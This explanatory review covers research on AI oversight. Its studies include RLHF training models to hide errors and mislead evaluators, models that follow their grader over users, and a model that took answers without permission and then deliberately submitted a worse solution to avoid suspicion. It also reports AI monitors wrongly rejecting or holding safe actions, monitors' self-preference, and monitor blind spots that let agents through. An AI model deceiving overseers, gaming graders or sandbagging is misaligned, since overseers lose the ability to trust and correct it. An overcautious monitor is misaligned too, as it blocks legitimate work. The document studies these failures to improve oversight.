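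In Yan's experiment, another 35 participants first wrote rules that allowed, forbade or required a prompt for each of four kinds of action. When prompted about actions beyond the task, they approved 67 percent, compared with 40 percent for participants who answered a prompt for every action. Rarity cannot explain the difference, because such actions made up about half of the prompts the rule-writers saw and 39 percent of those the other group saw. Perhaps the rule-writers assumed that their rules had already dealt with anything dangerous. But they saw prompts only for the kinds of action they had chosen to decide case by case, so the groups are not fully comparable. Participants in both groups reported feeling highly in control.

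### An experiment to separate the causes

A better test would use developers working on their own projects and, as in Anthropic's study, change only the text of a prompt. The researchers would insert the dangerous command at a random point and, as soon as the developer answered, hide it and ask what it would have done and how likely it was to cause harm. A developer who could not describe the command probably had not read it, but one who described it correctly and called it harmless had a false belief.

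The researchers would also change the suspected causes independently of one another.

| Suspected cause | What the researchers would change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Learned rarity | The share of dangerous commands among earlier prompts | Developers catch more when earlier dangers were common, after the same number of prompts |
| Fatigue | The number of earlier prompts, and whether there was a break | Developers catch fewer after many prompts and recover after a break |
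| Trust in other safeguards | Whether developers hear that a second check or a backup exists | Developers catch fewer when they hear about one |

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tried something like the first row, using letters. They mixed 50 extra screens that contained a target into 250 ordinary ones, and people found more of the rare targets on the ordinary screens. A later experiment suggested that people improved because targets seemed more common, not because of the feedback they received. But the extra targets only helped people find similar targets. If all the earlier dangers were deletions, developers might still miss a command that sent passwords to a stranger, so the experiment with developers would need several kinds of danger.

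### Replacing, redesigning or keeping the prompts

Anthropic argues that approval prompts interrupt developers' other work with dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, and that a program that doesn't get tired should make most of them. The company acknowledges that the program also makes errors, and recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

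That advice relies on the same kind of human review that did badly in the study. People might do better if they had fewer harmless prompts to read. Anthropic reports that letting Claude Code run commands in a sandbox without asking cuts its prompts by 84 percent. In a session with 50 harmless prompts and one dangerous one, cutting 84 percent of the harmless prompts and keeping the dangerous one would raise the dangerous share from 2 to 11 percent. The research on rare targets suggests this would help, but Anthropic has not reported testing people who review only high-stakes commands.

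Simon Willison, an independent software developer, agrees that automated checks are better than constant approvals. But he points out that the check still let 11 percent of the dangerous commands through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do serious harm.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, blame the design of agents when their overseers fail. Agents produce more material than people can follow, so users approve it by habit. As users do less of the underlying work, they lose the skill to judge it, a problem the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. Developers may then treat quick approvals as a sign of success and train agents to write confident plans that are easy to skim, which makes careful review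 even less likely.

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to give the overseer's needs as much weight as the agent's capability. Their proposals include deliberate pauses before consequential actions, reviewing related changes in one batch, breaks for the overseer, and automated checks to supplement human review. They therefore disagree with Anthropic less about whether to use such checks than about how much of the work people should keep doing.

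One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks the person to authorise a series of actions as they happen. The distinction is fair, but their evidence for lasting damage to oversight skills comes mostly from other uses of AI, such as writing essays, and from people's own reports. Anthropic's study shows a decline within one session, which might reverse after a night's rest. Researchers would have to follow the same developers for months to show that approving commands erodes skill.

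Some prompts may also be worth keeping because users learn from them what an agent does. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues found individual permission messages easy to understand, but no longer knew what the agent was doing once it could act without asking. Another found it hard to understand an agent's work from the final result alone. For such users, a prompt may be useful even if they approve it every time, because it keeps their understanding of the agent up to date.

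A log could provide the same information without interrupting anyone, and 58 percent of those surveyed wanted a lasting record of what the agent did. But people have to choose to read a log, and 42 percent said they sometimes cut short or skip their review of the agent's reasoning. Prompts can also mislead people. The developer who lost track without prompts had earlier stopped paying attention to them because the requests all seemed similar. Someone who has approved `python3 setup.py` a hundred times may conclude that the command is safe, although the agent can rewrite the script before the next request.

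## Evaluators' false beliefs during training

When people judge a model's work during training, the model learns from their judgements. A false belief at that stage can therefore do more damage than a developer wrongly approving a command, which lets one bad action through.

The best-known way to train a model on people's judgements is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Evaluators compare two pieces of a model's work and pick the better one. The developer uses their choices to train a second program, the *reward model*, to predict which work people will prefer. The developer then adjusts the original model by trial and error so that the reward model scores its work highly. Evaluators' random mistakes tend to cancel out, but if evaluators share a false belief, the reward model learns to score work as though the belief were true, and the original model learns to do whatever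 gives people that belief.

In a 2017 experiment, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recounts that the evaluators sometimes believed the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of it, so they gave positive feedback for the wrong behaviour. The program that moved the hand only had to come across a position that looked right, which required no information about the evaluators.

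### What the evaluator sees and what she believes

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically what RLHF teaches an agent when evaluators see only part of what it does. Let s be the full sequence of events and G(s) its *return*, which is its total value to the evaluator. She sees only a record o, such as a log. Her belief B(s | o) is the probability she gives to each sequence that might lie behind the record, and the return she expects is

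V(o) = Σ B(s | o) G(s),

added up over all the possible sequences. When she compares two records, she prefers o to o′ with probability

P(o over o′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(V(o) − V(o′)))),

where β is how consistently she picks the record she values more. If β is 1 and she values o two points more than o′, she picks o about 88 percent of the time.

Standard RLHF treats the evaluator's choices as if she had seen everything. It therefore learns V(o), the value she infers from her observations, instead of G(s), the value of what actually happened, and the resulting agent maximises how good its work looks to her.

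Lang and colleagues define two ways such an agent can go wrong, both by comparison with an agent that does what is truly best. It shows *deceptive inflation* if the evaluator overestimates its work by more on average and the work looks better to her. It shows *overjustification* if she underestimates its work by less on average but the work has a lower true return. Their example of overjustification is a student who spends a whole meeting going through last week's work in detail, so the supervisor is well informed but there is no time to plan the next steps.

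"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves that whenever RLHF prefers a suboptimal agent to a truly optimal one, the suboptimal agent must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same record. "Deceptive" describes the effect on the evaluator, so an agent can show deceptive inflation without knowing what the evaluator believes.

### An agent that hides its error messages

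In the paper's main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips. Installing the drivers earns 1 point, and installing CUDA earns another 10. A failed attempt at CUDA loses 5 points, and hiding the error message from the log loses 1 more. The total is 11 if everything works, 1 if the agent stops after the drivers, −4 after a visible failure and −5 after a hidden one.

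If only the drivers appear in the log, the evaluator cannot tell whether the agent stopped there or tried CUDA and hid the failure. If she thinks the two are equally likely, she values that log at −2, halfway between 1 and −5. The table gives the average returns for this evaluator when CUDA has a 50 percent chance of installing, and for a more suspicious evaluator when that chance is 10 percent.

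| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True return (50% chance of success) | How it looks if she suspects hiding at 50% | True return (10% chance of success) | How it looks if she suspects hiding at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and shows any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the agent should try to install CUDA and show any error, but RLHF trains it to hide errors because that looks better to the evaluator. This behavior is called deceptive inflation. RLHF would avoid it only if the evaluator were more than 83 percent sure that a log mentioning only the drivers conceals a failure.

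Her 50 percent estimate might have been accurate when training began. By the end, the agent always tries CUDA and hides its errors, so a log that mentions only the drivers always means a hidden failure. Her belief helped to shape the training that made it false. Lang and colleagues show that an evaluator who knew exactly how the agent behaved and reasoned perfectly would not be misled, but they consider such an evaluator unrealistic.

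In the second case, the CUDA installation will probably fail, so the agent should stop. But the evaluator is so suspicious of a short log that RLHF trains the agent to attempt the installation anyway, to show her that it isn't hiding anything. This behavior, called overjustification, loses 3.5 points on average.

Changing the evaluator's level of suspicion would not solve the second problem. If the chance of success is above zero but below one in three, stopping is the best choice. RLHF never learns to stop in this case, whatever she believes, because an agent that stops always leaves the suspicious log, while one that tries CUDA and hides its errors leaves it only when the installation fails.

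### Wrong answers that became more convincing

The evaluator in this example weighs probabilities more precisely than people do. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether real people are misled in a similar way. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs.

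For the question answering, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on such arguments, and the other on the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For the programs, they based the reward on passing each program's two simplest tests, because their evaluators usually wrote only two or three simple tests of their own. The reward matched the evaluators' verdicts nearly as well as those verdicts matched one another.

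The researchers then gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students ten minutes to judge each program. They paid the evaluators more for correct verdicts and did not tell them whether the model had produced the work before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Share of wrong work accepted (miss rate), before and after RLHF |
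|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

People approved of the models' work more often, although the models hardly became more accurate. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance by the end. Approval rose by only 6 points overall while misses (wrong answers that the evaluators accepted) rose by 24, which suggests that they also accepted fewer right answers. They had probably become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, which signal detection theory calls a fall in sensitivity, and not just more lenient.

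The students also tried at least as hard on the programs written after RLHF, spending slightly longer on each (558 seconds compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests. The wrong programs written after RLHF were harder to read and had fewer of the obvious mistakes that people check for first, so the students relied on their tests, which these programs often passed. One of them passed every test a student wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full set. The program that the model wrote for the same problem before RLHF passed 58.3 percent of the full set, but a first simple test was often enough to show that the model's earlier programs were wrong.

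On question answering, the trained model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers and argued for them more consistently. An untrained model might start by defending one answer and finish by defending the other, which exposed the error.

The time limits probably made these results worse, since the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, too long to read carefully in three minutes. The models were also very small by today's standards. But evaluators are often rushed in practice, and the Chatbot Arena reward model came from feedback that developers really used, so the evaluators' difficulties did not depend on a reward designed to produce deception.

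### What a developer could recover by knowing the beliefs

If a developer knew what the evaluator believed when she made each choice, he could treat that choice as a judgment of what she thought had happened. If she praised the robot hand because she thought it was holding the ball, he would conclude that she wants the ball held, and would reward only that.

Lang and colleagues prove how much a developer could learn this way. With unlimited comparisons and exact knowledge of B, he can determine the return apart from two things. One is a constant added to every return, which makes no difference to what the agent should do. The other is the *ambiguity*, written

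ker B ∩ im Γ.

Here Γ sums the rewards of individual states to give a return, and im Γ is the set of returns it can produce. The operation B averages returns according to the evaluator's beliefs, and ker B is the set of changes that leave all those averages the same. The ambiguity therefore consists of changes to the return that would not alter any of her choices.

The CUDA example is ambiguous in this way. When the installation succeeds, the log looks the same whether or not the agent would have hidden an error. Suppose the evaluator thinks both are equally likely. The developer can then infer from her choices only the average value of the two kinds of success, which is 11. Her choices are consistent with the true values, 11 and 11, but also with a value of 1 when the agent would have shown an error and 21 when it would have hidden one. A developer who chose the second pair would train the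 agent to hide errors, even though he had understood the evaluator's beliefs correctly.

Lang and colleagues tested the idea in four small simulations, with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew. Ordinary RLHF chose the wrong behaviour in all four, while accounting for the evaluator's beliefs led to the right behaviour in three. It failed in the first case in the table, where the ambiguity let the agent keep hiding errors. It succeeded in the second, but the theory predicted an ambiguity there too, and the researchers attributed the success to luck. The other two simulations used an example with no ambiguity, in which the agent could print a long log that the user didn't want.

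Real developers would know B only roughly. Lang and colleagues also prove that if there is no ambiguity, small errors in B lead to only small errors in the return. A harder problem is that B gives a probability to every possible sequence of events, and no evaluator has all those probabilities in her head.

### Covering the evaluator's beliefs

Lang and Forré assume instead that people think in terms of *features*, such as whether a piece of code is valid or has a security flaw. The true return is the sum of the features' values, each multiplied by how strongly the feature is present. The evaluator's rating is the same sum, except that each value is multiplied by how strongly she believes the feature is present. A *belief model* describes the features, their true strengths, the strengths she believes they have, and what the developer already knows about her values.

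Suppose an evaluator values valid code at 2 and a security flaw at −10. She rates a valid program at 2 because she hasn't noticed its flaw. Ordinary RLHF would then reward such code. If she never notices a flaw in any program, her ratings would be the same whether she hated or loved flaws, so knowing her beliefs would not help. But suppose she also rates another valid program −8 because she notices a flaw in it. A developer who knows what she noticed in each program can then work out that a flaw lowers a program's value to her by 10, and that the first program is also worth −8 to her.

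The evaluator can therefore misread some of the work and still teach the right values. But she must recognise each kind of problem in at least some of the cases where it occurs. If she never spots a certain kind of security flaw, for example, she cannot teach a model to avoid it, at least without some other information about what she values.

Nobody can write down an evaluator's exact belief model, so Lang and Forré propose a weaker requirement, *belief model covering*. One belief model covers another if, for any values that the second allows, the first has values that produce the same true returns and the same ratings. They prove that a developer can replace the evaluator's real belief model with any model that covers it, if the replacement leaves no ambiguity.

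That proviso matters because a covering model always has at least as much ambiguity as the one it covers. In a toy world where a robot hand presses a button, a model that treated mirror-image scenes as equally valuable left no ambiguity, but some remained under a more permissive model that let a scene and its mirror image differ in value.

Lang and Forré suggest finding a covering model by using the internal representations of a large AI model, which are the numbers it computes as it reads. One version of the AI model, with the evaluator's level of understanding, would read what she saw. The developer would find weights that turn this version's representations into predictions of her ratings. He would then apply the same weights to a second version, which reads the full record and understands it better. If this works, the result is the rating she would have given had she understood what happened.

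The hard part is making the first version share the evaluator's blind spots. If she lacked information, the developer could withhold the same information from the AI model. If she saw the code and failed to understand it, he might tell the AI model to think like a typical evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version from its training. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of their proposal. A model told to think like a person might still represent the flaw internally, since models sometimes represent the truth of a statement even when their answer is false.

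Lang and Forré prove their theorems, but their proposal is preliminary, and they leave testing it to future experiments. One result from Wen and colleagues suggests caution. Other researchers had used a *probe*, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, to detect bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it, and it worked almost perfectly. When Wen and colleagues tried an improved version on the model that had learned through RLHF to mislead people, it did little better than chance. But that model was small, and Lang and Forré's proposal assumes a very capable one.

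### Models that follow their grader

So far the agent has not needed any beliefs about who judges it, but newer models sometimes reason explicitly about their *grader*, the program that scores their work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured what they call *reward-seeking*, the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

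A model that does what the grader rewards is hard to distinguish from one that does what its developers want, because the two behave identically whenever the grader and the developers agree. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore set up a disagreement. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. The documents for one copy described a grader that rewarded one way of writing code and users who preferred another. The documents for the second copy swapped these preferences. If each copy then wrote code in the style its grader rewarded, the model was following the grader. The researchers avoided stating the preferences in a prompt because a capable model might have recognised that as a test.

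The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that aimed only at capability. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, company leaders or an invented EU law. When the researchers set those other parties against one another, the model's preferences changed much less over the run.

In another test, the model could either keep a promise to be honest with a supervisor or break it to complete a task. The late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded completion and OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. When the documents said the reverse, it broke the promise only 9 percent of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The late version's honesty thus depended heavily on whether it thought the grader would reward honesty.

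Without any of these documents, the late version already broke the promise about as often as in the 87 percent condition, so the documents that favoured completion did not make it much less honest. The other copy changed much more. It became honest because it believed that the grader wanted honesty, although its documents said that OpenAI's leaders did not.

These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the figures do not describe the model that OpenAI released. The trend also varied between tests and came from a single training run. In a separate experiment with gpt-oss-120b, a freely available OpenAI model, the average difference between the model's two copies rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after training that rewarded it for cheating on tests.

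Højmark and colleagues also collect signs of similar reasoning in other recent models. During training, early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check. Claude Mythos, another Anthropic model, obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

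A developer who sees a model behave well in tests may wrongly believe that it is reliable. The model might behave differently when it thinks that nobody is grading it, or that the grader wants something else.

### Which tasks a better check would fix

Giving evaluators more information would solve some of these problems. If an evaluator sees and correctly understands everything that happened, her choices determine the true return up to a constant. Showing her the full log would fix the problem in the CUDA example. But it would not be enough when she can see the work and still not understand it, as with the students in Wen's experiment, who could read and run the whole program.

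Another remedy is to base the reward on a program's check of the work instead of the evaluator's opinion. Wen and colleagues tried this by rewarding their models only for correct work. The models became more accurate, and the evaluators' miss rate rose much less than before. So when a task has a definite right answer and the check covers the whole task, as with a calculation or a computer-verified mathematical proof, evaluators' false beliefs should no longer affect what the model learns about getting the answer right.

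The check must also be thorough. The reward that had taught the model to write misleading programs was checkable too, but it required a program to pass only two tests. The better reward required it to pass the full set, which averaged 34 tests per problem. Even 34 tests can miss a fault, so a developer who treats a pass as proof that the program works is also mistaken.

Training against a check also improves only what the check measures. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers to the reading questions, the model's explanations did not become more convincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure. An overseer who later has to judge the model by its explanations would gain little from such training.

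Checkable rewards do not prevent a model from learning to follow its grader either. The grader in Højmark's documents scored code automatically. The researchers doubt that a wider range of training tasks would solve this, because a model that correctly predicts what each grader rewards will score highly on all of them, so training will not correct its behavior.

Much of the work people now give to agents, including research reports, advice and changes to live computer systems, has no complete check. Developers can use other AI models to grade it, but those models also make errors. They can also combine many quick judgements with a few laborious ones in which the evaluator sees everything, an option that Lang and colleagues mention. A partial check may miss serious damage. For a job like Grigorev's clean-up, a test that looked only for leftover duplicates would give full marks to an agent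 that had also deleted the live site.

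## When the overseer is itself an AI model

AI models grade other models' work during training, review code, compare answers and, like the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, decide whether an agent's command may run. Philosophers disagree about whether such models believe anything, but studying oversight doesn't require an answer. Here, an automated overseer acts on a mistaken belief if its verdict changes when someone describes the same work or its author differently, with no change in the evidence, or if its verdict relies on a false assumption about the supervised system, such as that the user has agreed to a deletion.

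An overseer can be right to change its verdict when it is given a description of the model that did the work. Learning that a weak model wrote some code, for example, is a reason to look harder for errors. The change shows a mistaken belief only if the description carries no information about whether the work is good.

### Claims of careful checking

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zihan Chen and colleagues tested how five models respond to these empty descriptions. They built 19 tasks from restaurant reviews. In one, a user wants a French restaurant in Nashville with low prices, good food and good service. An AI assistant recommends either a restaurant that meets all three requirements or one that is too expensive. The overseer reads customer reviews, including a complaint about an $80 meal at the expensive restaurant, and accepts or rejects the recommendation.

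The researchers varied how much checking the assistant claimed to have done. There were four levels:

- no claim at all;
- a four-step summary;
- a walk through each requirement;
- the same walk-through plus a statement that the assistant had re-examined one requirement, which was the violated one whenever the recommendation was wrong.

The researchers made the claims by filling in templates that supported right and wrong recommendations equally well, so the claims didn't help an overseer tell which recommendations were right. In half of the trials, each review also had a label naming the restaurant it described.

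The models made 4,551 usable judgments. They rejected more than 99 percent of the wrong recommendations at every level, and in 98 percent of those cases they named the requirement the restaurant failed to meet. But three of the five models also rejected correct recommendations more often as the claims became more elaborate.

| Overseer | Correct work rejected, unlabelled reviews, from no claim to the fullest | Correct work rejected, labelled reviews, from no claim to the fullest |
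|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% to 96% | 25% to 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% to 75% | 26% to 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% to 58% | 5% to 30% |
| Two Claude Opus models | 22% to 30%, and 26% to 37% | no clear rise |

Across all five, each step up in claimed checking multiplied the odds of a wrongful rejection by 1.44. Sensitivity hardly changed, so the decision criterion had shifted.

Labelling the reviews cut the odds of a wrongful rejection by about two thirds. Without labels, the overseer explained about 60 percent of its wrongful rejections by saying it could not tell which restaurant a review described, which is ignorance rather than a false belief. With labels, this explanation disappeared. The rise that remained in the three open-weight models is harder to excuse. In about half of the remaining wrongful rejections, the overseer treated a requirement that no review confirmed as one the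 restaurant had failed.

Qwen3-Next-80B reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one, so its confidence was little help in spotting errors. Gemma's confidence fell by almost 16 points when it was wrong, so a developer could at least have sent its low-confidence rejections to a person.

Whether extra suspicion is harmful depends on how common errors are. Half of the recommendations in this experiment were wrong. In the first section's example, 50 of 10,000 actions are harmful, and a miss counts 99 times as much as a false alarm. There, an overseer with the average error rates on unlabelled reviews would produce a loss of about 3,950 if the agent made no claims, and 5,970 if it gave a detailed account. Approving everything would produce a loss of 4,950, so an overseer given the detailed account would do worse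 than one that approved every action.

The reassuring half of the result is limited because the review that exposed the error was always on display. The experiment shows that these models did not disregard contrary evidence in front of them because an assistant claimed to have checked, but it did not test what they would do if the evidence were missing or buried in a long log, as it often is when an agent reports on its own work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a reason to doubt that they would do as well. When the company let its classifier read the agent's messages and tool results, the classifier did worse on a test of real cases in which agents had overstepped. Anthropic suspects that the agent's framing influenced the verdicts. An account of careful work might therefore make an overseer too strict when it can check the account and too lenient when it cannot.

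### Actions that resemble famous accidents

Models can also judge an action by how it looks instead of by the evidence about it. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) contains 106 workplace scenarios in which a model must either allow an agent's action or hold it for review. Across 30 combinations of model and settings, the models held 28.1 percent of the actions they should have allowed, but allowed only 1.0 percent of those they should have held.

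Thirteen of the scenarios were "mirrors", which looked like public incidents but contained reassuring evidence. The models got 98.5 percent of the incidents right and 63.8 percent of the mirrors. In one incident, an agent was about to send 12,400 welfare debt notices although a legal review had found the calculation unlawful, and all 30 combinations held the notices. In the mirror, the agent had a single notice to send, and signed checks confirmed the legal basis, the recipient's eligibility and due process. Only six of the 30 combinations let it be sent.

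The right answers are partly a matter of judgement, since a cautious overseer might have asked whether the signatures were genuine. When Serdar and Mertayak replaced their answers with the majority view of three other raters, the rate of wrongful holds rose to 41 percent. When they instead left out 17 scenarios with a possible flaw, it fell to 19 percent. In both cases, wrongful holds far outnumbered wrongful approvals.

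### Models that judge their own work

Developers often ask a model to check its own work. *Self-preference* is the tendency of an AI judge to favour its own output. It is hard to measure because a strong model's high ratings of its own output may be accurate.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested for self-preference with writing style removed. Ten models each repeatedly picked 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then rated their own and one another's picks. Seven of the ten gave their own picks higher scores on average. This preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the picks and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that put more than 80 percent of their ratings on two adjacent scores.

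The researchers then told the judges who had made each pick, sometimes falsely. The same picks scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale when labeled "your own selection" than when labeled "another language model", regardless of who had made them. This closely fits the definition of a mistaken belief, since the labels did not indicate quality.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every AI judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges did. The judges favoured answers from other models in their family by about as much. They did not know who had written each answer, and telling them changed the bias by only about 8 percent.

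A model acting as a judge may favour its own output because it recognises its own writing. According to *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges favoured their own output most when they correctly identified it as theirs. A judge may also favour its own answer because it cannot solve the problem. Whatever led it to a wrong answer may also make that answer convincing, and it might be equally convinced by a similar model's wrong answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore counts as self-preference only how much more a judge favours its own wrong answers than those of a comparable model. Chae and colleagues report that this work traces almost 90 percent of the apparent self-preference to judges' difficulty with the questions.

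The effect is more worrying when a model has to decide whether its own action is safe. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the same action both in a fresh conversation and as something the model had just done. The models usually rated it sensibly in the fresh conversation, but often rated it safer or more correct when it appeared as their own. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve insecure code. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, and at 0 after leaking them itself.

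Merely stating that the model had written the code usually changed the score by less than half a point out of ten. The shift in the story experiment was also small, at 0.43 on a seven-point scale, so both studies suggest that a stated author changes the score slightly. Only Khullar and colleagues tested placing the action in the model's own turns of the conversation, and there the shifts were sometimes very large.

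The same study shows how an accurate test on the wrong task can lead a developer to trust such a monitor too much. Developers often test monitors on a fixed set of actions that other models or people produced. In one such test, the monitor rated correct code above faulty code in 99 percent of pairs. When it judged code it had just written, the figure fell to between 89 and 92 percent.

### Errors that overseers share

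If a model approves its own mistakes, a developer might add a model from another company as a second overseer. How much this helps depends on how often the two models make mistakes on the same cases.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each model was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Using models from different companies did not help much, because leading models' errors were about as correlated across companies as within one.

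Suppose that two monitors each miss a share m of harmful actions, and that the correlation between their misses is ρ. The share that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m).

Suppose two AI monitors each miss 8 percent of harmful actions. Of 1,000 harmful actions, the first monitor misses 80. If the monitors' misses are independent, the second misses only about 6 of those 80. If their misses have a correlation of 0.56, it misses about 48. In that case, a developer who assumed independence would expect the second monitor to catch 92 percent of what the first one missed, but it would catch only 40 percent.

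Correlated misses can change whether a developer should approve an action. Suppose that one in four of the actions sent for review is harmful, and that both monitors approve every harmless action. With L = 99 and B = 1, the developer should approve an action only if the chance of harm is below 1 percent. After one approval, the chance is 2.6 percent. A second, independent approval would reduce it to 0.2 percent, but an approval from a monitor with correlated misses reduces it only to 1.6 percent. The developer should therefore block the action, but will approve it if they treat the two approvals as independent evidence.

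An AI reviewer that is right 92 percent of the time overall may still miss most of an agent's errors if it tends to fail on the same tasks as the agent.

Adding more judges does not remove the problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated that a panel of nine models carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5 percent of the total, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. More capable models may also share more of their errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites a 2025 analysis of more than 350 models in which the larger, more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. In that analysis, when two models both erred on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time.

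Using a different model as a reviewer can still help. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text that a Claude model had written. Two fresh reviews by that model found 42.7 percent of the errors, and replacing one of them with a review by another company's model raised the share to 56.7 percent. But two reviews by the strongest of the other models did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A lightweight model from another company did no better than the original model reviewing its own work.

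Weaker models tend to fail on different cases from strong ones. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, errors by leading models and by small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07, and adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the independent information in the panel. But this independence helps only if the added judges are right often enough. On one of the two test sets, a simple majority vote of the mixed panel was slightly less accurate than a vote among just GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

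### What the overseer cannot see

Two overseers also share an error when both lack the same piece of information. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that was asked about the price of adding a second floor to a house and replied that its sources did not give one. The answer reads like appropriate caution, and a judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When the judge also saw the sources, it found the price in the first one.

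In a larger test, three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source material and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Access to the source made a larger difference than the choice of judge, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

A judge's mistaken verdict can also damage the work it is supposed to improve. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its answers on the advice of a judge that had not seen the instructions. The share of instructions the answers followed fell from 84 to 70 percent. When the researchers told the model to revise without advice, the share rose to 87 percent.

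Commands raise the same difficulty, because what a command does depends on where it runs. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routine clean-up command that deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another. An overseer that reads only the command sees the same input in both cases, so it must get one of them wrong. The effect of Grigorev's "terraform destroy" also depended on where it ran. When Wu and colleagues showed an overseer what a command had done in an isolated copy, the overseer let through less harm and blocked less harmless work.

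Claude Code's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or what its tools returned. Anthropic left these out so that neither the agent nor a malicious web page could persuade the classifier to approve something. As a result, the classifier may not be able to determine where a detail came from. If the agent asks to cancel a particular computing job that the user never named, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked the job up or invented it.

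Delegation can also mislead the overseer. The main agent's instructions appear in a sub-agent's conversation where a user's message normally would, so a classifier that saw only that conversation would treat every task as authorised. Anthropic therefore has the classifier also review the task when the main agent delegates it.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented to the action. In one, a user had asked the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes, and the classifier formed the false state belief that this permitted overwriting the project's shared history. More context can correct some of these errors. After Apollo Research attacked the classifier with invented cases, Anthropic gave it more information about the project, such as whether the code was public, and its miss rate on such attacks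 fell from 12 to 7 percent.

### Two very different scores for auto mode

Anthropic's tests suggest that auto mode catches most dangerous actions, and far more than human approvers do. The first independent evaluation, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), found much worse performance. It introduced AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for routine work on computer systems. In each, the user's aim is clear, but the request leaves open exactly which things the agent may touch, how many of them, or how risky the change is. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0 percent of those that went beyond what the user had authorised (95 percent confidence interval 74 to 87).

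Part of the gap arises because auto mode sends only some kinds of action to the classifier. In the test, 36.8 percent of the actions were of a kind that auto mode allows without review. The table leaves these out and compares only the classifier's own decisions.

| Test | Unacceptable actions allowed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 52 real cases of overstepping, and 10,000 ordinary actions | 17% | 0.4% |
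| Anthropic: 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 5.7% | not measured |
| Anthropic: clearly dangerous commands, August 2026 | 11% | not reported |
| Ji and colleagues: 160 reviewed actions in ambiguous tasks | 70.3% | 31.9% |

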